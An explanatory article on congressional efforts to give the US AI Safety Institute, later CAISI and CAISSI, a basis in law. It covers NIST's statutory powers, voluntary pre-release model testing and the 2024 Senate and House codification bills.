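# Efforts in Congress to Give the US AI Safety Institute and Its Successor, CAISI, a Basis in Law

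## What is the US AI Safety Institute, and what would it mean to codify it?

The US AI Safety Institute was the original name of the federal office that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The office still exists but has been renamed twice.

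Congress did not create the office, and no statute requires it to exist, lists its duties or provides for a director. Codifying it would mean passing such a statute. Members of both parties have introduced bills to do this since 2024, but none had become law as of early December 2026.

### Founding

The institute was announced on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. Press reports sometimes give other dates, but in a call for research partners dated 2 November, NIST (2023) wrote that the announcement was made at the summit "yesterday". Earlier that week, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department many tasks, and the department presented the institute as a way to carry them out.

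The institute's main job would be to evaluate the most advanced AI models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's founding press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would also help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers. The department promised cooperation with similar institutes in allied countries, starting with Britain's.

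In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. In its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established", which may explain some of the confusion over its age. A year after Biden's order, the department reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute and gathered a consortium of about 280 members.

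### A measurement agency, not a regulator

NIST has worked on measurement since Congress founded it, under another name, in 1901. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, provides official time, and maintains a public database of software vulnerabilities. Some of its computer security standards bind federal agencies. Its standards are mostly voluntary for private companies, which adopt them because customers expect it or because another agency has written them into a rule. NIST does not license AI models, and it cannot fine a developer or order one to hand over a model.

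An office inside NIST has the same limits by default. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and then sets national safety standards. The AI office runs the equivalent of the crash test and can write guidance, but it cannot turn either into a rule. No developer needs its approval to release a model, and a bad test result has no legal effect. "We're not going to regulate it," Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary under President Donald Trump, told an awards ceremony in May 2025, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

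### Testing a model before release

Since the office cannot compel anyone, it relies on developers agreeing voluntarily to let it test their models. The institute announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set the framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The memorandums also provided for joint research on measuring capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to each company. Memorandums of this kind are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

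A pre-release test usually begins when the developer gives the testers access to a near-final version of the model, sometimes with its safeguards turned down. The testers set it tasks with checkable results, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. They run the same tasks on older models so that they can compare the scores. They may also attack the safeguards by trying to talk the model into answering requests it should refuse. The testers report their findings to the developer, who decides what to do about them.

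Success in such a test is easier to interpret than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network is clearly able to, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompting or another week of work. Testers rarely get as much time before a launch as they would like.

The institute and its British counterpart ran their first joint tests of this kind in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The office also tests models that are already public. NIST's list of the office's work includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The office needs no permission to test these. The agreements matter most for closed models, which outsiders cannot examine before release unless the developer gives them access.

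The rest of the office's work is guidance on how to test well. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The comment period, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), runs to 22 February 2027.

### Three names

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI and the source of the office's current name. The sequence so far:

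- **US AI Safety Institute**, from 1 November 2023
- **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, from 3 June 2025
- **Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)**, from autumn 2026

Neither change went through Congress. Lutnick announced the first, along with a narrower mission, in a press release (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The second followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As Stanciuc explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so only the label changes. The office had its new name by 12 October, when Reuters used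 it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The task list on the office's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### How an office can exist without a statute

Congress creates departments and most agencies by statute, but it does not specify every office within them. The laws behind the Commerce Department and NIST give their leaders general powers to hire staff, divide up work, sign research agreements and spend money on broadly described purposes. A secretary who wants a new office can assign people and part of the budget to it, appoint a head and announce it. The institute came about this way, which is normal, since federal departments contain many units that no act of Congress mentions.

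A later secretary can use the same powers to rename the office, reassign its staff or close it, within the limits of civil service law and the terms of its funding. The Associated Press has described CAISI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which overstates its independence. It sits inside NIST, under a director who answers to the Secretary, and no law protects it from either of them.

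A codifying bill typically directs the Secretary of Commerce or the director of NIST to establish a center and lists its functions. It may also specify how the center's head is chosen, require reports to Congress, protect the confidential data that companies share, or include a sunset clause, which ends the law's effect on a set date unless Congress renews it. Once such a bill is law, only another law can abolish the center outright. How firmly the statute binds the executive branch on everything else depends on its wording. "Shall" creates a duty, while "may" leaves a choice. Duties also vary in strength, since a duty to "support research" is much easier to satisfy nominally than a duty to publish a particular report every year.

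### Authorization and appropriation

Bills of this kind are authorizations. An authorization is a law that establishes a program or office. It may also set a ceiling on funding, usually by authorizing the appropriation of a stated amount for a given fiscal year, but it does not provide the money. That requires an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write authorizations for NIST, while the appropriations committees write the yearly bill that funds it.

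Congress regularly appropriates less than it has authorized, and sometimes nothing. It also funds much work that no authorization names, through broad appropriations to the parent agency. The AI office is funded this way. It has no authorization of its own, but the Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Codification would therefore not guarantee the office any money, but it would give supporters a figure to cite when the appropriations committees decide what NIST gets.

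### The route of a codifying bill

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee's chair largely controls what happens next, and most bills get no further. The rest go to a markup, a meeting where the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to advance it. On 25 June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

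After markup, a bill must pass the full chamber. The House can pass it by simple majority under terms that its leaders set, or by a two-thirds vote under a faster procedure. The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, so a single senator can block one by objecting. Overcoming an objection takes days of floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate, and Senate leaders seldom spend that much time on a bill about a small office. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes it, two thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

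Small bills often pass as part of larger ones instead. The favorite choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Much of what gets added to it has little to do with defense. The version for fiscal 2026 included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Lawmakers also use it for codification. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to use the next defense bill to write into law the federal cybersecurity agency's role in a long-running system for tracking software flaws, after trouble over the system's contract the year before. Lawmakers can add measures to spending bills in the same way. But an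 unrelated measure needs the goodwill of the leaders who negotiate the final text, and they tend to drop whatever might slow the larger bill down.

Every bill also has a deadline. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. The last chance to pass unfinished bills is the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and that date. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over, however far it got the first time. This has already happened to the Future of AI Innovation Act. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it with two colleagues in 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. Its sponsors then failed to get it into that year's defense bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI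 innovation bill*, and Cantwell and Young had to reintroduce it in 2026.

### Does the missing statute matter?

One can reasonably argue that the office does not need a basis in law. It has lasted three years and survived a change of party in the White House, while remaining in NIST and continuing to test models. A statute would not by itself provide funding, and unless Congress also gave the office power to compel testing, developers could still refuse it.

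The case for codifying the center is that the executive branch has rearranged it so easily. Lutnick changed its name and mission by press release. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days; his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. It also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, though the draft guidance on uplift came out later that month. None of these steps needed Congress's consent. The number a statute would have prevented depends on its terms, and a law that merely required the center to exist would have prevented very few.

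## On what legal authority has the office worked without a statute of its own?

The office uses powers that Congress gave to NIST as a whole. Congress has long allowed NIST to develop tests, sign research agreements and publish results, and since 2021 it has also given the agency specific duties concerning AI. Presidents have influenced what the office works on, but its legal authority comes from statutes, which is why it outlived the executive order that prompted its creation.

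### NIST's general powers

The broadest of these statutes is the NIST Act, the 1901 law that founded the agency, with more than a century of amendments. Its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 272*, authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the act's purposes. A long list of functions and activities follows. Congress wrote much of it with factories and laboratories in mind, but several items fit AI testing well:

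- **Testing:** developing "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems"
- **Agreements:** signing contracts, cooperative research arrangements and "other transactions"
- **Advice:** advising "government and industry on scientific and technical problems"
- **Foreign partners:** cooperating with scientific and technical institutions abroad, such as the British institute
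- **Publication:** publishing technical data that matter to industry or the public and "are not available elsewhere"

In 2022, Congress expanded NIST's power to make agreements to include "other transactions", which fall outside the usual federal rules on purchasing and grants, and let NIST set whatever terms it considers appropriate.

The text covers AI models because a model is a system in the ordinary sense of the word. Most of the listed activities, however, depend on the cooperation of others. NIST can test a model that a company supplies, but the act gives it no way to obtain one from a company that refuses.

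### The AI provisions

Congress addressed AI specifically in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defense bill. Under the act's opening provision, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the president "shall establish and implement an initiative", meaning a coordinated federal program on AI. This provision does not create a testing office.

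The 2020 act's main provision for NIST is a section it added to the NIST Act, usually called section 22A and codified at 15 U.S.C. § 278h–1. It begins "The Institute shall", where "the Institute" means NIST, not the AI Safety Institute. The section requires NIST to "advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" and related methods for AI, and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. Congress also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

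The passages closest to the office's work use "may" instead of "shall". NIST's director may support research on the "safety and robustness of artificial intelligence systems", including their security, control and ability to withstand attacks. The director may also set up testbeds (test facilities) to study the conditions that lead AI systems to fail. Congress added the authority for testbeds in 2022. That year it also passed a short provision, titled *Artificial intelligence* in the U.S. Code, which requires the director to "continue to support the development of artificial intelligence" and to carry out the 2020 act's activities.

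So by November 2023 Congress had already authorized nearly everything the institute would do, though it had not called for an institute. NIST appears to regard these provisions as sufficient authority to test companies' models. Its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is a contract for companies that submit language models to a separate NIST program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. The agreement cites the NIST Act's list of functions and section 22A as its legal authority. It also bars use of the program for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes".

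### Agreements with companies

A 1986 law also lets federal laboratories enter into cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, a laboratory and an outside partner can pool staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property for a specified research project. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner.

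CRADAs suit AI testing because they come with confidentiality rules. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from its partner. It can also protect, for up to five years, project results that would have been confidential if the partner had supplied them. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a standard template. CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data without exposing it. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two would study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay secret.

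The agreements with the large developers are harder to classify. NIST called its 2024 documents with OpenAI and Anthropic memorandums of understanding and named no statute when it announced them. They could still be CRADAs, because the 1986 law defines a CRADA as "any agreement" that meets certain conditions, whatever its title. They could equally rest on the NIST Act's general clause on agreements, which the 1986 law leaves intact. Either legal basis would allow the testing, and the difference between them matters mainly for confidentiality.

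### Did Biden's executive order create the institute?

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October, did not create the institute, although the two are closely connected. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce several kinds of guidance, including a generative AI companion to the risk framework and guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws. He also told NIST to start work on ways to measure what AI models can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to help make testbeds available.

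None of these instructions mentions an AI safety institute. By contrast, the same part of the order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish a different body, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and cited the statute that allowed this.

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute two days later, in a separate announcement. The headline began "At the Direction of President Biden", and Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, a law firm's summary, also attributes the decision to him. Biden wanted the institute, but the department set it up separately, using its existing powers.

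### Compulsory reports and voluntary tests

Another part of the order, easily confused with the institute's testing, did compel companies to act. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. As Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explained, this requirement relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry.

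Until the department wrote its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

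The reports covered a company's own activities and tests, and the order did not require the company to let government staff test the model. A developer could therefore have been legally required to tell the department how its model did on a biological weapons test, yet free to refuse testing by the institute. The main link between the reporting requirement and the institute was NIST's red-teaming guidance. Once NIST issued it, companies would have to report the results of tests based on it.

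### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 executive actions, including Biden's order. The revocation ended the reporting requirement in Biden's order and its instructions to NIST, though the 270-day deadlines had passed the previous July.

Trump's order did not affect the institute's legal powers, since a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. The order includes a standard clause to that effect, which preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". NIST could still test models and sign agreements after the order was issued.

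That explains why the institute could survive, but the administration could still have closed it. Trump also told two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. The institute was an obvious candidate, given its ties to Biden's order, but the administration chose to keep it.

CAISI also kept its earlier testing agreements but renegotiated them to match the administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" under updated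 memorandums. The executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit models for a separate government review, but even there participation was voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### One model, from agreement to report

Suppose an American developer is about to finish a new closed model and plans to release it in six weeks.

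The office asks the developer to sign a testing agreement. The NIST Act's clause on agreements allows this, as does a similar clause in section 22A, and the two sides could also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The developer can decline, and none of these laws penalizes it for doing so.

If a developer signs an agreement with the office, it supplies the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Access depends entirely on the agreement, so the developer has a second chance to refuse at this stage. If the agreement is a nonbinding memorandum like those of 2024, the developer can withhold a particular model, send it late or supply only the version with full safeguards, and outsiders might never notice.

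To test a model, the office relies on the NIST Act's language about testing methods and on section 22A's language about safety and robustness. Experts from other agencies may take part because the Act lets NIST cooperate with other departments. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still stop the test by switching off the testers' access.

The office sends its findings to the developer under NIST's power to advise industry, and the same clause lets it advise the rest of the government. The U.S. Code lets NIST publish technical data but does not require it to publish these findings, and confidentiality law limits what it can include. The public may therefore never learn what the testers found. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

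None of the laws used along the way lets the office delay the release, whatever the results.

### What these laws do not provide

The clearest gap in the office's authority is that no statute described here lets it demand access to a model. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act came closest, but it covered information about models, not the models themselves.

The office also has no protected budget. Congress authorized $64 million for all of NIST's AI work under section 22A in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, but reserved no share for the office and set no figure for later years. NIST's duties under the section continue, and Congress can still fund them, but the Secretary and NIST's director have wide discretion over how much of the money goes to the office.

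These laws also do not guarantee that the office will exist. They place duties on NIST, which could fulfill them without the office. For example, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory developed the separate language-model testing program described above. If a Secretary closed the office and left AI standards and testing to NIST's laboratories, it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the law.

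Existing law already protects much of the information that companies share with the office. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly, holding that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Model weights and unpublished technical details would very likely pass that test. The exemption only permits an agency to withhold information, but a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without legal authorization.

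Results that the office produces itself are less protected from disclosure. The exemption covers information obtained from someone outside the government, and it is unclear how much of a government test report fits that description. A CRADA helps because it carries the five-year protection for results, which a memorandum that does not qualify as a CRADA would lack.

The larger gap is that none of the laws above generally prevents a regulator from acting on what it learns in CAISI's tests, which NIST has reported evaluators from across the government may join. The NIST Act bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information "to regulate the activity of any entity", but only when companies shared that information for NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. One draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give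 AI developers a similar protection. Without it, a developer that provides a model for testing with its safeguards removed has to trust that no agency will use the results against it.

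## What did the bills of 2024 propose, and how far did they get?

Two bills in 2024 would have given the institute a basis in law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have kept the institute's name and added programs on testing facilities, foreign cooperation and public data. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act was much shorter and would have given the institute a new name without the word "safety". Neither bill would have let the government demand a model from a company or delay a model's release. Both cleared committee by voice vote, but neither had reached the floor when Congress left to campaign for the November election.

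### The Senate bill as introduced

Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178 on 18 April 2024. Her first cosponsors were Young, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. By the autumn, LegiScan's *US SB4178* (2024) listed a Republican, a Democrat and an independent as additional sponsors.

The original text of the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who also directs NIST, one year to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The bill did not mention that an office with almost the same name had existed for months. The sponsors clearly meant the existing office, since the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads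 Global AI Innovation*, describes the bill as authorizing it.

The institute's mission had three parts: helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, helping the federal government use AI, and promoting standards and innovation. Its duties were broad. They included:

- measurement research on the safety, security, capabilities and limitations of AI models
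- "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", with red-teaming where the institute's director thought it appropriate
- evaluations of how foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) might affect the products built on them
- guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm
- voluntary guidelines on labeling AI-generated content, respecting privacy and documenting training data

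The Under Secretary would appoint the director, who could hire staff, sign agreements and accept gifts, except gifts from foreign governments. The bill would also let NIST hire 30 technical experts under a special authority, up from 15, and extend that authority through 2035.

The bill also proposed a testbed program, which NIST would run in coordination with the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have supercomputers and can handle classified work. The program would prioritize security risks, such as models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers could volunteer their foundation models for testing, and the government could publish the findings for a general audience. This voluntary testing was the part of the bill most like the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements came four months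 later.

The institute would coordinate with its counterparts abroad. Under a separate section, the Commerce Secretary, the Secretary of State and the White House science office would have to seek a coalition of "like-minded governments" on AI standards. Other sections covered public datasets, prize competitions and a study of regulations that hold back AI.

The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and its testbed section did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

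### How the sponsors narrowed the bill before the markup

The committee planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported on 30 July that Cantwell was negotiating with Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, over which AI bills to include in the markup and how to change them.

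Cantwell and Young then offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's entire text. Their substitute, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, removed the institute's duties to research model safety, regularly evaluate capabilities, work on foundation models and develop guidelines for tracking incidents. It kept only the first part of the institute's mission, voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The remaining duties included assessing systems with public or voluntarily provided information, supporting red-teaming, testing whether existing evaluation methods work, and developing guidelines on AI-generated content.

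The substitute also removed most references to safety. In the section on the institute, the word remained only in the names of the institute and its consortium. The original bill's guidelines on "safe development" became best practices for "reliable and secure development". Some of these cuts may have come from the talks with Cruz, but the text does not show who asked for them.

The institute could still have tested for dangerous capabilities under the narrower list. Its functions "include" the listed items, so the list was not exhaustive, and NIST's general powers would have covered the rest. But the substitute would have made it easier for a future director to drop these tests, because it no longer named them as a duty.

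The substitute was firmer in other ways. It cut the deadline for establishing the institute from a year to 90 days. It also placed the institute explicitly within NIST by adding section 22B to the NIST Act, right after the section on AI that Congress had passed in 2020. But it dropped the provisions on the institute's director, staff and gifts.

The substitute also added confidentiality rules. Anything a company considered confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the institute could see it. The institute could share aggregated information after removing anything that identified the source. The company would decide what was confidential, whereas under existing law an agency or a court can reject a company's claim.

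Under a similar rule in the testbed section, only NIST and the company could see the company's confidential material, even though NIST and the Department of Energy would now run the testbeds jointly. Read literally, this would have kept Energy Department scientists from seeing information they needed to run tests at their own laboratories, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

The substitute also limited the testbed program to seven years. The Energy Department would normally charge for the use of its laboratories, although the Commerce Secretary could waive the charges. The bill authorized no money to pay them. The substitute kept the voluntary testing of foundation models and extended it to AI agents and robots built on them, but removed the provision for public reports on the results.

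### The markup of 31 July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the substitute, with amendments, by voice vote (*Executive Session*, 2024). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together, so there is no list of who opposed the bill.

A comparison of the filed substitute with the text that the committee eventually reported to the Senate shows what changed. The main additions were:

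- a ban on the use of the institute's resources by entities under the control or influence of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- a bar on China joining the planned coalitions on AI standards until the US Trade Representative finds that it has met its World Trade Organization commitments
- a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could raise private money to support NIST
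- three new topics for federal prize competitions: understanding how AI models work internally, protecting AI companies' intellectual property from hackers, and modernizing old government software
- certifications and yearly audits for "temporary fellows", meaning contractors, consultants and other people who work for an agency without being federal employees
- a presidential directive restricting federal policies on race, sex and AI

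Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote the prize topics, which match the text of an amendment published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz proposed the directive. The reported bill does not list the sponsors of the other additions.

Most of these changes would have affected the institute only slightly. The foreign access ban would have applied to it directly, and the fellows provision could have affected its staffing. Each fellow and the head of the agency would have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only government officials may make. Inspectors general would also have reported who was paying the fellows. Offices could still have used outside experts, but with more paperwork.

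### Cruz's amendments

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments before the meeting. Axios reported that one would have replaced the entire bill. The committee rejected several others that would have weakened Biden's executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

At the markup, Cruz argued that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials". Neither version of the bill put White House officials in charge. The original required the Under Secretary to coordinate with the White House science office when setting up the institute, but the substitute removed this. Cruz also objected to the role of "members of big tech". Technology companies could join the institute's advisory consortium, as they already had, but the bill gave the consortium no vote over the institute's work.

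It is less clear how many of Cruz's amendments passed. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Senate Commerce Committee advances* that several did, while MeriTalk wrote that at least one did. Both described the directive on race, sex and AI. The fellows provision also fits Cruz's complaint about industry influence, though that does not prove he wrote it.

The directive would have applied to all federal agencies, not only the institute. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to prohibit agencies from requiring, recommending or encouraging 13 listed ideas in their policies on AI and other automated systems. The first nine were general statements about race and sex, such as that one race is inherently superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist. These nine closely follow a list in an executive order on diversity training that Trump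 signed in 2020.

The last four items were about AI. Agencies could no longer encourage developers to design systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts", meaning worse outcomes for one group even when no one intended them. They also could not recommend changing training data for that purpose or assessing a system for such effects before release. The final item covered government reviews of developers' data to check that it matched an agency's own view of bias or misinformation.

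These restrictions would have applied to NIST and therefore to the institute. For example, institute guidance on testing AI systems that screen job applications could have violated the directive if it recommended checking, before release, whether a system rejects more applicants of one race. The amendment would also have put NIST's existing guidance in doubt, because the agency's work on AI risk treats harmful bias as one of the main problems to manage.

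The bill that emerged from the markup therefore authorized the institute and also restricted what it could recommend. Congress's published table of contents for the 2026 version of the bill includes the section on temporary fellows but no section matching this directive.

### The House bill

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September 2024 with three original cosponsors: Ted Lieu, a California Democrat; Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee; and Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat. With support from both committee leaders, the bill reached markup two days later.

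The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* dealt almost entirely with one office, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. It directed the Under Secretary to establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the Under Secretary would have no duty to create it if Congress provided no money. The director would be the Under Secretary or someone the Under Secretary chose.

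The bill's list of activities matched the institute's work more closely than the Senate's final list did. The first activity was evaluating "the capabilities and limitations of artificial intelligence over time". The center could also do measurement research to support voluntary standards, help other agencies manage AI risks, and work with allies and international standards bodies. All of these were optional, since the bill provided that the center's activities "may" include them.

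A shorter list, worded with "shall", required the Under Secretary to support research on AI risks, including "demonstrable safety risks", and to assess how AI systems could threaten economic or national security. The other requirements on the list concerned efficiency, such as using existing federal investments and avoiding duplication with NIST's laboratories. Neither this list nor the optional one required the center to test a particular model, test models before release or publish the results.

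The bill would have required a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and measures of success. It would also have required confidential and anonymous ways for employees, outside researchers and members of the public to report violations of scientific integrity rules, which are meant to protect research from political and other improper interference. The Senate bill had no comparable provision for the institute.

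The House bill authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025 and nothing for later years. Fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024, less than three weeks after the markup, so the bill was unlikely to become law before the year began. The center would have expired six years after enactment. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, noted that the bill would extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts from 2027 to 2029, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

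The House bill's limits on the center were much more detailed than those in the Senate bill. It gave no agency new regulatory authority and did not require any company to share data. It also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company had provided for the center's work "to regulate the activity of such entity". Existing law does not give developers that general assurance.

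On 11 September the committee approved the bill by voice vote with amendments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the center would test, among the bill's endorsers. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Senate bill. The companies' support is not surprising, since both bills kept participation voluntary and the House bill would have protected companies that took part.

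### Why did the House leave "safety" out of the name?

Neither the bill nor the committee's summary of it gives a reason for the name. The name clearly did not reflect a decision to drop safety from the center's work, since the center's stated purpose included US leadership in evaluating the safety of AI systems. The bill also uses the word "safety" more than a dozen times, usually at the end of the phrase "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety".

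The most likely reason for the new name is political. Republicans controlled the House, and their party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which many people associated with the institute. Cruz had attacked the "radical AI Safety Institute" six weeks before the House markup. A new name let Republicans vote for the office's work without appearing to endorse one of Biden's projects. The words "advancement" and "reliability" also suited members who wanted to present the center as a help to industry.

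The Senate committee had done the opposite, keeping "safety" in the institute's name but removing it from the list of duties.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the Senate bill as the committee reported it with the House bill as introduced.

| | Senate: S. 4178 | House: H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
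| Placement | Within NIST, through a new section of the NIST Act | Under the Under Secretary who directs NIST, through a new section of the National AI Initiative Act |
| Duties | Assess AI systems, support red-teaming, develop voluntary best practices and guidelines | May evaluate AI capabilities and do measurement research; must support research on AI risks and assess threats to security |
| Funding | No amount for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
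| Confidentiality | Exemption from public records requests for whatever a company considers confidential; access only for the company and the institute | No new exemption from public records requests |
| Ban on regulation | No new enforcement authority | No new enforcement or regulatory authority; no use of shared information to regulate the company that provided it |
| End date | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years after enactment |

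The Senate bill set no end date for its institute, and the duty to establish it did not depend on new funding. The House bill offered a sum of money and a clearer mandate to evaluate what AI models can do, but it made most of the work optional and would have expired around 2030.

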